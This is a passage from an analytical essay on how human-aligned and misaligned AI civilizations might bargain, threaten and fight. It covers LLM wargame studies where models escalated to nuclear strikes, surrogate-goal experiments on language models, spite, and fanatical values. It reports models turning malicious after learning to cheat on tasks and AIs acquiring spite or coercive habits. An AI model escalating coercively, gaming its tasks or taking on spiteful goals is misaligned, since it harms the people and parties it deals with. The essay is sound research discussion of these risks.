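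Restraint did not protect the models that showed it. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, which came to expect that it wouldn't retaliate and took advantage. In games against them with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. Credible signals did not reliably prevent escalation either. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, but the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

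Some of this comes from the rules, since a model that conceded would lose ground and the scoring didn't reward it for avoiding a war. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes another rule, under which random accidents could make a nuclear-level action more severe but never less. There were 46 such accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, while Gemini deliberately chose the other.

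*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) replies that games like Payne's provide data about language models but not about how people behave in a crisis. Panda and Reddie aren't surprised that the models escalate, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or live with defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and keep their doubts for private meetings that aren't covered in the models' training data. If this explanation is right, the models are reproducing a bias in that data, and different data might produce different behaviour.

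Jensen and colleagues found less escalation in a test with no opponent and no score. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one action from a short list. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

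The language a model reasons in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in which a nuclear launch was certain to win and the enemy couldn't retaliate. In one version, the model's side was already winning comfortably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of English runs, but in none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the English prompt and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese.

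All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's test, recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation in Jensen and colleagues' study, and never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games. The rules and wording of each test seem to have affected its choices more than any fixed attitude to threats did.

We can learn very little about mature civilizations from these experiments. The models played roles that researchers had written for them and based on human states. They couldn't make binding commitments or inspect each other, the abilities that matter most in the theory of threats. No experiment compared an AI that served its makers' wishes with one that didn't. The most useful lesson is probably that a model can look harmless in one setting and become coercive when the situation changes, as GPT-5.2 did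 when it had a deadline.

### What a threatener can aim at

A neighbour can hurt a paperclip maximizer only by destroying its paperclips or the factories that make them, which are behind the maximizer's defences. The worst possible result for the maximizer is a universe with no paperclips. A civilization that cares about suffering usually cares about it wherever it happens, so a neighbour could hurt it by creating suffering minds on computers deep inside the neighbour's own territory, and could keep adding more. This assumes that digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

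Suppose that by spending 0.02, a neighbour can do 0.05 of harm to the paperclip maximizer or 0.3 of harm to the caring civilization, each by its own standards. If both civilizations decide case by case whether to give in to threats, the neighbour can get at most 0.05 out of the maximizer but almost 0.3 out of the caring civilization. The caring civilization will therefore receive more threats and larger demands. If the neighbour misjudges the caring civilization and carries out a threat, it will cause a great deal of suffering, whereas a threat carried out against the maximizer would only destroy some metal.

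A human-aligned civilization couldn't easily avoid being vulnerable to threats by choosing among humane moralities. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) go through the main families of moral theory and argue that people with nearly any plausible value system would want to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, though they would disagree about what to give up to prevent it. A classical utilitarian might accept some suffering in return for a larger amount of happiness. Someone who thinks that no happiness can make up for torture might give up almost anything to prevent it, and is therefore much easier to extort unless they have bound themselves not to give in.

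The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) points out that AIs in conflict might cause harm as a tactic even if none of them wants it for its own sake. But the argument so far has considered only threats against a human-aligned civilization. If its neighbours care about suffering, they can be threatened too, possibly by a misaligned AI from Earth.

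| | Civilization from Earth is humane and human-aligned | Civilization from Earth is an indifferent misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour cares about suffering** | Each could threaten the other with suffering, but both have scruples | Earth's AI could threaten the neighbour with suffering |
| **Neighbour is indifferent to suffering** | The neighbour could threaten Earth's civilization with suffering | Neither has much reason to use suffering as a threat |

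Misalignment removes one civilization that could be threatened in this way but adds one that has no scruples about making such threats. It makes suffering from these threats less likely if most neighbouring civilizations are indifferent to suffering, and may well make it more likely if most of them care about it. Nobody knows which kind of neighbour is more common. If aliens find aligning AI as hard as people do, many neighbours could be indifferent even if the species that built them were not.

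### Almost-aligned AI

Values close to human ones but slightly wrong could be worse than either kind in the table. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's 2021 observation that beings with values unrelated to ours would tend to create less of what we value, but also less of what we abhor. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with one of them has no reason to cause suffering deliberately. An AI whose training almost succeeded has goals that do involve suffering, so a small mistake in those goals could matter enormously.

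The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this a near miss. Its example is a language model that OpenAI was training to avoid text that people rated badly, until a bug made the training reward that text instead. A less obvious case would be an AI that wants to fill the universe with happy minds but has the wrong idea of what happiness is. On this view, small improvements in alignment could increase the risk of such failures, and the guide concludes that alignment work doesn't reliably reduce s-risks. It also gives reasons why alignment work could reduce them, such as that an unaligned AI might be especially willing to start conflicts that lead to great suffering.

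A near miss could go wrong in bargaining even if none of its values were reversed. It might care enough about suffering for a neighbour to exploit that concern, but lack the good judgement or human advice that would help it deal with extortion. It might also have learned that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and threaten its neighbours accordingly.

How much this matters depends on how errors happen. A reversal as simple as OpenAI's bug should show up quickly in testing. A subtly wrong idea of happiness, or a bad negotiating habit that never mattered on Earth, might not. Near misses matter more if AI trained on human writing tends to keep somewhat human values, though most near misses would probably be mixtures of good and bad rather than the reverse of what people wanted.

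### Paying others to be kinder

Caring about suffering also gives a civilization a reason to reduce it elsewhere. An indifferent neighbour might cause suffering unintentionally, for example by running detailed simulations of evolving life or by using digital workers that can feel pain. Suppose the neighbour could avoid this by giving up 1% of its computing power, and a caring civilization would give it resources worth up to 5% of that computing power to stop. Any amount in between would leave both better off. A paperclip maximizer in the caring civilization's place would never make the offer, so the suffering would continue.

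If indifferent civilizations cause a lot of suffering as a side effect, these trades could prevent more suffering than threats cause, but there are no good estimates of either quantity. The trades could also encourage extortion, because a neighbour that knows someone will pay to stop cruel simulations has a reason to start some. The payment is an honest trade only if the neighbour would have run the simulations anyway. A caring civilization would therefore need to know what its neighbour was planning before it learned of the payment, perhaps by inspecting records from before they met, and pay only for improvements on that plan.

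### Surrogate goals

A civilization could also try to change what its neighbours threaten. The idea goes back to 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggested giving an AI an extra, "meaningless" goal that would attract threats away from its real goals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a business owner, Bob, who leaves some decisions to an AI. Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his AI to care just as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the AI refuses and she burns it, she loses the same $100 she would have spent on advertisements, but Bob is unharmed.

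Between civilizations, B might choose some harmless kind of crystal and have its AI treat the manufacture of these crystals as seriously as the creation of suffering minds. For this to work, making the crystals must cost A as much as creating the suffering would have, and B's AI must be just as likely to give in to either threat. With the numbers used before, the possible outcomes are:

| What happens | Result for A | Result for B if A threatens suffering | Result for B if A threatens crystals |
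|---|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A threatens and B gives in | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| A threatens, B refuses and A carries it out | −0.02 | −0.3 | 0 |

If B gives in 60% of the time, A gains 0.052 on average from either threat. B loses 0.18 on average from threats of suffering and 0.06 from threats of crystals. A has no reason to prefer one threat to the other, so B needs to add a small incentive. If B's AI gives in to threats of suffering only 58% of the time, those threats are worth slightly less than 0.05 to A, and A will choose the crystals.

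B still makes the same concessions as before, so a surrogate goal doesn't protect it from losing territory. The advantage is that it doesn't make A worse off. If B instead refused ever to give in, A would lose its gains and might respond by trying to look more determined. B also doesn't have to estimate how likely A is to make a threat, as it would if it offered A a fixed payment to go away.

### Safe Pareto improvements

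A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Almost any peaceful settlement is a Pareto improvement on war, but two sides can fail to agree on which settlement to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) looked for changes that avoid this problem because they leave everyone at least as well off however the bargaining would have gone. They called these safe Pareto improvements, and surrogate goals are a special case.

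In their model, people leave a game to representatives without knowing how the representatives will play it. The people may still be confident that the representatives would play any two games with the same structure in the same way. If so, they can instruct the representatives to play a second game with the same structure, in which a less harmful outcome replaces the worst one. In the table above, the threat of crystals has the same structure to the two AIs as the threat of suffering, so B's AI responds to it in the same way, whether by giving in or refusing. Nobody has to predict which it will do or agree on what would be fair, because the only change is what happens after a refusal.

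This depends on both sides bargaining exactly as they would have otherwise. In the last section's demand game, clashes became more common when they did less damage, since each side had less to lose by holding firm. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) asked when agents that maximize expected utility would choose safe Pareto improvements for themselves. Their agents act through programs that can read each other and renegotiate if the first round of demands would lead to a bad outcome. Under what they consider mild conditions on the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers to be willing to renegotiate, at least up to the point where it gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. Roughly, the conditions require that an agent doesn't expect others to bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and Clifton also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee an agent more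 than this payoff, so it limits the agent's losses but may still leave it with the efficient outcome it likes least.

### Making a surrogate goal credible

Alice must believe that Bob's AI really minds her burning money as much as it minds the advertisements. Once she has made the threat, Bob would like his AI to refuse her demand, since he loses nothing if she burns the money. If she expects the AI to refuse, she will go back to threatening his business. A surrogate goal therefore works only if the AI would make real sacrifices for something its makers consider worthless.

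A human-aligned civilization might have the most to gain from a surrogate goal, but, as with treaties, it may find one harder to adopt credibly if people can overrule its AI. A neighbour would have to judge whether a parliament would give up a galaxy to prevent someone from making crystals. Forethought's open questions include whether surrogate goals would be credible when humans are still involved, and over long periods. People could again give an AI the final say in dealings with neighbours, but they would have to do so before the first threat arrived, because afterwards they would have strong reasons to change their minds.

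Private information causes another difficulty, because B may not know how much carrying out each threat would cost A, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a threatener that privately knows these costs, which may depend, for example, on how others would react. In the example above, suppose that making crystals still costs A 0.02 but creating suffering costs it only 0.01. A threat of suffering is then worth 0.056 to A, and a threat of crystals only 0.052. To attract A to the crystals, B's AI could give in to threats of crystals about 63% of the time instead of 60%, but this makes threats more profitable and so encourages more of them. Or it could give in to threats of suffering only 56% of the time, but this leaves A slightly worse off than before and gives it a reason to resist the whole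 arrangement. If B doesn't know A's costs, it can't be sure of drawing every threat to the surrogate while leaving A exactly as well off.

Some threateners will ignore the surrogate whatever B does. A neighbour might not understand it, might want to frighten others with a display of cruelty, or might be spiteful and get nothing out of making crystals.

### Tests in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are all several generations old. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business on whose behalf the model makes decisions. Each scenario had an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas. They wanted the model to respond to the threat to burn money exactly as it would have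 responded to the ordinary threat, and otherwise to behave as before.

Before the test, Oesterheld and colleagues adjusted the instructions to correct two problems from early trials. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers suspect that people in the training texts rarely make pointless threats, so models respond as if there were a reason to worry about the pizzas.

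Explaining surrogate goals to a model and asking it to adopt one worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked best, although it was tested only on GPT-3.5. A method with three separate steps was a close second. The model first decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat. In a fresh conversation, the model then sees only the rewritten version and decides what to do. This hides the fact that the original threat was harmless. Knowing that might have made the model less willing to give in, which is the same temptation Bob faces.

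The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and simple instructions alone changed them by more than 10% when the models answered without reasoning first. GPT-3.5 was poorly suited to the three-step method because it refused to rewrite the threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

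It seems fairly easy to make a language model act as if it had a surrogate goal, at least when it can only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues expect more difficulty when the target has other options, such as responding with its own advertisements, or when a threat would involve a third party. None of the scenarios included a real threatener that could choose between the two threats, so the experiments did not test whether one would trust the surrogate goal enough to target it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with and without a surrogate goal.

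## Spite, vengeance and fanatical values

Spite means valuing the frustration of another agent's preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Surrogate goals don't work against a spiteful agent, because it wants the harm itself. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives three examples. An agent with general spite wants to harm others whoever they are. A vengeful agent wants to harm those it thinks have wronged it or broken some norm. An agent may also be spiteful towards one group, such as another species, and treat everyone else normally.

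Spite can look a lot like punishment, but the motive is different. A civilization that punishes only to deter would stop if punishment didn't affect anyone's future behaviour, while a vengeful one would carry on. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between punishment and spite with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, whereas capuchin monkeys did it whenever the partner had more, regardless of how the partner had got it.

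### What spite does to the bargaining range

Spite fits into Fearon's model. Suppose A values an outcome at its own payoff minus s times B's. With s at 0.5, A would give up one unit to make B lose three. A share x of the prize is then worth x − s(1 − x) to A, and war is worth p − cA − s(1 − p − cB). A prefers peace when x is at least p − (cA − s·cB)/(1 + s). If B isn't spiteful, it accepts any division that gives A up to p + cB, so the bargaining range shrinks from cA + cB to (cA + cB)/(1 + s). If both sides have the same s, the range shrinks to (cA + cB)(1 − s)/(1 + s).

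The table shows the effect when the sides are equally strong and each loses 0.1 by fighting. A negative s means a side cares about the other's welfare.

| A's s | B's s | A's share in divisions that both accept | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | Only 0.50 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.53 | 0.33 |
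| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.60 |

Spite alone makes war unavoidable only if there is a great deal of it. If the two sides have different spite weights, sA and sB, the width of the bargaining range is (cA + cB)(1 − sA·sB) divided by (1 + sA)(1 + sB), which is positive as long as sA·sB is less than 1. A civilization with no spite can therefore always find some division that a spiteful neighbour prefers to war.

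Moderate spite is dangerous because it shrinks the safety margin that protects both sides from other problems. Suppose striking first raises A's chance of winning by 10 percentage points compared with being attacked. Two sides without spite still have room for a stable peace, because their range is 0.20 wide. If both sides have an s of 0.5, the range is only 0.07, which is smaller than the 0.10 first-strike advantage, so they will fight. Spite also makes private information more dangerous. In the earlier example, where A didn't know whether B was resolute, A risked war when the chance of a resolute B was below about 57%. With an s of 0.5, A risks war when that chance is below 67%.

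Spite also makes a vulnerable neighbour a more tempting target. Without spite, the least that A will accept depends on its own costs and its chance of winning, not on B's costs. With an s of 0.5, if war would cost B 0.3 and A only 0.1, A insists on at least 0.53, which is more than the 0.5 it would expect to win from a war that cost it nothing. A civilization with billions of people to lose would be in B's position.

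A vengeful civilization bargains normally until it thinks someone has wronged it. One stray weapon or misunderstood manoeuvre might be enough to make it think so. If each side then believes the other started it, both become spiteful, and the bargaining range falls from 0.20 to 0.07 just when they need a settlement.

### How training could produce spite

An AI that wants only paperclips has an s of zero, because it doesn't care whether anyone else is satisfied. Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce something worse.

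The first is that spite can work as a commitment device. If others can see that an agent would enjoy hurting them, they expect it to fight and offer it better terms. In the table, A's spite moves the middle of the range from 0.50 to 0.53, and Nash's bargaining solution picks the middle in this case. Training that rewarded A for its share of the prize would therefore favour some spite, even if nobody intended it. If B became equally spiteful, the middle would move back to 0.50 and both would have less room for a deal. Economists have studied the same process in evolution, where natural selection can favour altruism or malice because of how others respond to it. The process depends on others seeing the preferences, so it should be weaker when AIs train against opponents that can't see their preferences.

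Training can also reward spite directly. If developers run several AIs in the same environment and keep only the one with the highest score, an AI gains as much by lowering its rivals' scores as by raising its own. Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, create the same incentive. An AI trained mostly on such games might learn to want others to lose.

A third possibility is that AI learns spite from people. If people retaliate even when it brings them no benefit, an AI that learns to copy human decisions will copy that too. It may also copy human mistakes. Negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, and an AI that learned from them might treat a neighbour's gain as its own loss even when it wasn't.

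Some experiments suggest that language models picked up human habits of this sort. *Outraged AI* (2025) gave models a task that psychologists use to study costly punishment. One player divides 30 points with another, and an observer can spend up to 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Emotion influenced the models' decisions more than the cost of punishing did. They could have learned this from the many stories in which people punish unfairness at their own expense.

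Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested for something closer to envy by letting eight models choose how many points to give themselves and a rival model. In one set of options, a model could take 5 points and leave its rival 7, take 4 and leave 1, take 2 and leave −2, or take −1 and leave −6. With the weights used above, a model picks the first option if its s is below about 0.17, the second up to 0.67, the third up to 0.75 and the last above that. Some models gave up points to reduce a rival's advantage, while others maximized their own score. When asked directly, the models mostly denied any such tendency. The test can't show that they valued the rival's loss for its own sake, because a model that thinks it is in a contest may just be trying to win. The test also used invented moves for the rival.

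The remaining route Macé and colleagues describe is faulty generalization, where an AI learns something useful in training and applies it too widely. For example, several AIs might learn to cooperate because each would punish a cheater forever. Nobody cheats, so the punishment is never carried out, and training never corrects it even though it is far too harsh. The AIs might also come to value punishment for its own sake, since "hurt anyone who cheats" is simpler to follow than working out when punishment would do some good.

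Malice can also appear after training that had nothing to do with it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* mentions models that turned "evil" after further training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, or after learning to cheat on their tasks. The Center's explanation is that a model learns from its training texts which traits tend to go together in a person, so later training that strengthens one trait may also bring out the others. On this account, an AI could become cruel without ever being rewarded for cruelty, because it had learned to act like the sort of character who is cruel.

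Spite can arise by any of these routes even if alignment succeeds, but alignment affects whether it lasts. Taylor points out in *Measurement Research Agenda* that a fully intent-aligned AI would want to remove its own spite if its operator didn't approve of it. If the operator did approve, the AI would keep it. Human-aligned civilizations should therefore have only the spite that the people in charge endorse, while misaligned ones could have any spite that training left behind.

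### How spiteful people are

Most people aren't spiteful towards strangers who have done them no harm. Watson and colleagues let 346 online participants earn points worth a little money, then spend up to ten of them to change an anonymous partner's score. Each point spent raised or lowered the partner's score by three. About 66% of participants spent points to raise it, 25% left it alone and 8% spent points to lower it. Of the 16 spiteful participants who answered a follow-up question, only 9 correctly reported what they had done, so the true rate of deliberate spite may be even lower. Earlier experiments had found spite in 10% to 40% of people, but many of those experiments only let participants choose between hurting someone and doing nothing.

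These choices imply rough values of s. Someone who gives up one point to take three from a partner has an s of at least a third, and someone who gives up one to give the partner three has an s of minus a third or lower. In the bargaining model, the range is half its usual width when both sides have an s of a third, and twice its usual width when both have an s of minus a third. By this measure, a civilization with the attitudes of the typical participant would be easier to make peace with than a paperclip maximizer. This is weak evidence about decisions over galaxies, though, because the participants were deciding about a few cents and the word "partner" may have made them more generous.

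Vengeance is much more common. Macé and colleagues quote a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which concludes that deterrence may be one of the weakest motives for revenge. People often say they want to prevent future harm, but when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it would deter anyone. In economic games, they take revenge on people they know they will never meet again. Deterrence may still explain why humans evolved to be vengeful. If so, human vengeance is itself an example of faulty generalization.

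Hostility to outsiders has probably caused even more harm. Macé and colleagues note that the wish to inflict great harm on other groups is more widespread than general spite and seems to have played a large part in genocides. One hypothesis is that this wish evolved because groups competed for mates and resources. Aliens would be more foreign than any human outsiders, but they would arrive without the centuries of grievances that usually feed such hatred.

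*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay by Althaus and colleagues, defines fanaticism as the combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. By their count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800.

The count depends on what qualifies as fanaticism. A reader commenting on the essay pointed to the massacre of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which the United States encouraged while presenting itself as a champion of freedom. The reader took this as evidence that confident worldviews that claim to be rational can be just as dangerous. Althaus replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame. That may be right, but if any ideology counts as fanatical once its followers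 support mass killing, the claim that fanatics do most of the killing follows largely from the definition. The massacre is still good evidence that ordinary human societies can produce people who think this way and give them control of an army.

### When money makes a deal worse

The best experimental evidence on how people bargain over fanatical values, which rule out any partial settlement, comes from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its ally Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in question. Ginges and colleagues classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees as moral absolutists, because they also said they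 would refuse any trade, however much it benefited their people.

Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, the basic version asked settlers to accept Israel giving up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added a US payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third instead added that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. The refugees and students read similar deals about their own sacred claims.

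As bargaining theory predicts, people who weren't absolutists objected less when the deal included money or some other material benefit. Such offers made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Absolutists objected less when the other side gave up something it held sacred. Among absolutist settlers, this cut the odds of strong support for violence to about a quarter. Among absolutist students, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. Participants didn't think these deals were any more likely to work, so the other side's sacrifice itself seems to have made the difference.

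*Sacred values in intergroup conflict* (Sheikh, 2013) describes research in which both rewards and penalties for giving up a sacred value made people more determined to keep it. A civilization with such values would therefore be hard to extort, though neighbours who didn't know this might still try.

It's less clear how firmly people hold these values when their own side begins to change its mind. *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* found that Palestinians who treated the issues as sacred were less open to social influence. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a small study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, found that participants became less willing to fight and die for a cause after learning that their peers were less willing. This was as true for sacred causes as for others, though participants were also more outraged when the cause was sacred.

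This suggests that sacred values are harder to satisfy than ordinary ones in some ways and easier in others. A neighbour can't buy a holy region from people who think selling it would be a betrayal, but it might win them over with an apology or a formal recognition of their rights, which would take almost no resources. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would sell the region for enough metal and wouldn't be swayed by an apology.

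### Demands that can't both be met

In a simple model of fanatical values, a civilization demands some minimum share and treats anything less as worthless. Suppose two equally strong civilizations each demand at least 60% of a region. Any division leaves at least one of them with less than 60%, and that side would prefer war, which gives it an even chance of getting what it wants.

The destruction from war does little to deter these sides, because each needs 60% of the region. If war destroys a fifth of the region, the winner still has 80%. With the same losses, ordinary sides would have a range of peaceful divisions from 40% to 60%. Here, destruction doesn't deter either side until it exceeds 40% of the region and would leave even the winner with too little.

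As with other indivisible prizes, a lottery can still help. If both sides care even slightly about having more than their minimum, they should prefer a coin toss for the undamaged region to a war with the same odds. If war would destroy more than 40% of the region, the toss is far better for both, because war would leave neither with anything it valued.

But both sides would have to bind themselves to accept the result, and a fanatical loser has an especially strong reason to cheat. If the toss decided only who got 60% and who got 40%, a risk-neutral loser would have no reason to fight, since 40% is as much as war would give it on average. A fanatical loser considers its 40% worthless and would use it to fight for any chance of winning.

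Fanatical people may refuse the lottery because staking a holy place on a coin toss could seem as much of a betrayal as selling it. An AI that needed 60% of the region to build an enormous machine would be just as rigid in its demand, but it would not object to the lottery, because it would care only about its chance of building the machine.

A fanatical civilization does quite well against a more flexible one. In this example, a risk-neutral neighbour would accept 40% to avoid war, so the fanatical side gets its 60% peacefully. If it insisted on 65%, the neighbour would prefer to fight. Fanaticism therefore has some of the advantages of a firm commitment, and causes the same kind of disaster when both sides have it.

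Two fanatical civilizations may also have nothing to fight about, since civilizations from different stars are unlikely to hold the same places sacred. Conflict is much more likely if a creed also covers how others may live. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Nazism, which required the elimination of other peoples and so left no arrangement that could satisfy both sides. A civilization that considered alien ways of life an abomination would have the same problem with every civilization it bordered. An AI could have a similar goal, such as ensuring that no other AI exists anywhere.

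Fanatical beliefs can also worsen other causes of war. Althaus and colleagues argue that people who think God or history is on their side tend to overestimate their chances of winning, and that others will believe a fanatic's threats more readily than a fanatic's promises. If someone thinks you are evil and deserve to suffer, you have good reason to believe their threats but much less reason to believe their offers of peace.

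### Whether cruel values could survive reflection

Althaus and colleagues doubt the common hope that people would give up such values if they had aligned AI to help them think. They argue that the worst futures may come from obedient AI controlled by fanatical or malevolent people. They use "malevolent" to describe people with strong traits such as sadism, psychopathy and narcissism.

An obedient AI would serve a cruel ruler as faithfully as a kind one, so a more ambitious proposal is for AI to do what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be. But many fanatics think an infallible authority has already given them the truth, so they reject the idea that learning more should change their beliefs. Some wish they were more devout and less merciful. Following their idealized preferences might therefore make matters worse.

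The essay describes a hypothetical leader of a theocratic state who gets control of superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands of people. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. This would be so painful that an AI with his interests at heart might spare him and try to make the world fit his beliefs instead. The remaining option is to align AI with a set of principles rather than with any person's wishes, which helps only if reasonable people choose the principles.

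The argument seems strongest for people who want others to suffer and are glad when they do. It is weaker for people whose cruelty depends on factual mistakes. Someone who hates a group because of an imaginary conspiracy might stop hating it if an AI showed there was no conspiracy, provided they were willing to look at the evidence. Many people aren't willing. Althaus and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. Most of those people aren't fanatics, and refusing to give up a faith is very different from wanting to hurt unbelievers, but the survey does suggest that better information won't change everyone's mind.

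Malevolence may be just as hard to correct. *What is malevolence* describes cruelty and vengefulness as matters of degree and notes that they are compatible with moral convictions. A ruler who enjoys punishing people may sincerely believe that justice requires it, and so see no reason to reconsider.

Althaus and colleagues also tried to measure how many people want extreme punishment. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked whether, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11% to 14% agreed and also said elsewhere in the survey that the most evil people should suffer forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserved it, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

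These alarming figures probably overstate the danger. It is easy to agree with an abstract statement about evil people, and some participants may have answered without much thought. Althaus and colleagues mention both problems, and possible differences in translation. Many who agreed would presumably be horrified if someone actually built such a place.

Althaus and colleagues think fanatics probably won't win control of the future. The three countries whose governments they consider clearly fanatical produce only about 0.5% of the world's economic output. Fanatics also tend to make enemies of potential allies, and their contempt for evidence slows their science. But they are more willing to seize power by force, and advanced AI could make a regime almost impossible to overthrow.

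Fanatics might also end up with a small part of space, rather than all or none of it. Even 1% of the reachable universe would be enough to border several other civilizations. If a war that began there drew in the rest of humanity's descendants, the fanatics' influence on foreign relations would be far out of proportion to their territory.

Their influence might also grow if people with modest wishes sell their claims on distant galaxies to those who care more about them. The buyers would include utilitarians who want to fill the galaxies with happy people, but also anyone who wants to spread a creed or punish the wicked. Even if most of a civilization's citizens were tolerant, the least tolerant could end up owning many of these galaxies.

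### Hatred, compassion and indifference

An AI with an arbitrary goal seems a safer neighbour than a fanatical human empire. In another comment under the essay, Althaus contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but don't want to make anyone suffer and remain open to trade and compromise. A paperclip maximizer is a pure conqueror in this sense. It would take a neighbour's territory if doing so took few resources, but it would accept any deal that gave it more paperclips than war would, and it would have no interest in revenge afterwards.

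An arbitrary goal can still be as uncompromising as any creed. For example, an AI might need most of a region for a single project, or refuse to tolerate any risk to its reward records. Its neighbours couldn't appeal to its conscience or wait for a more moderate generation to take over. They would have to find a deal that satisfied the goal unchanged, and such a deal might not exist.

Human values include hatred, but also compassion and tolerance, and people have long lived alongside others they thought were wrong about important things. In the bargaining model, compassion widens the range by more than an equal amount of spite narrows it. When A was spiteful (s = −0.5) and B was compassionate (s = 0.5), the range was 0.33 wide, compared with 0.20 when neither cared about the other. B might end up with as little as 0.20 of the prize, but there would be more settlements that both sides preferred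 to war. This counts in favour of human-aligned civilizations only if their compassion extends to aliens. Most people sympathize more with those who resemble them, and they might feel very little for a neighbour that was itself an AI.

An AI with one of the distorted copies of human values described earlier could combine human vengefulness with the inflexibility of a machine. How many misaligned civilizations would be like this depends largely on how much of human psychology AI absorbs from training.

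The frequency of conflict probably depends mostly on the typical ruler, and typical people compare fairly well with an indifferent AI. But a few extreme cases could matter more than all the rest for how much harm conflict does. Suppose one human-aligned civilization in fifty had rulers who wanted their enemies to suffer, and its conflicts caused a hundred times as much suffering as those of each of the other 49. That civilization would account for about two thirds of the suffering that all fifty caused.

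## Whether training sets these traits and whether they last

Traits such as caution or spite affect a civilization's first meeting with a neighbour only if they last until then. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, that meeting typically comes 0.2 to 2.2 billion years from now. For a trait to have at least an even chance of lasting a billion years, a constant risk of losing it must be below about 0.07% per million years. The risk probably varies, though. It seems highest early on, when an AI is still changing fast, and again when neighbours come into view and the AI has a reason to change how it bargains.

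By the time they meet other civilizations, human-aligned and misaligned civilizations might be much alike, either because both redesigned themselves to bargain well or because competition eliminated other designs. A neighbouring civilization would then have little reason to care which kind came from Earth.

### Rewriting one's own goals

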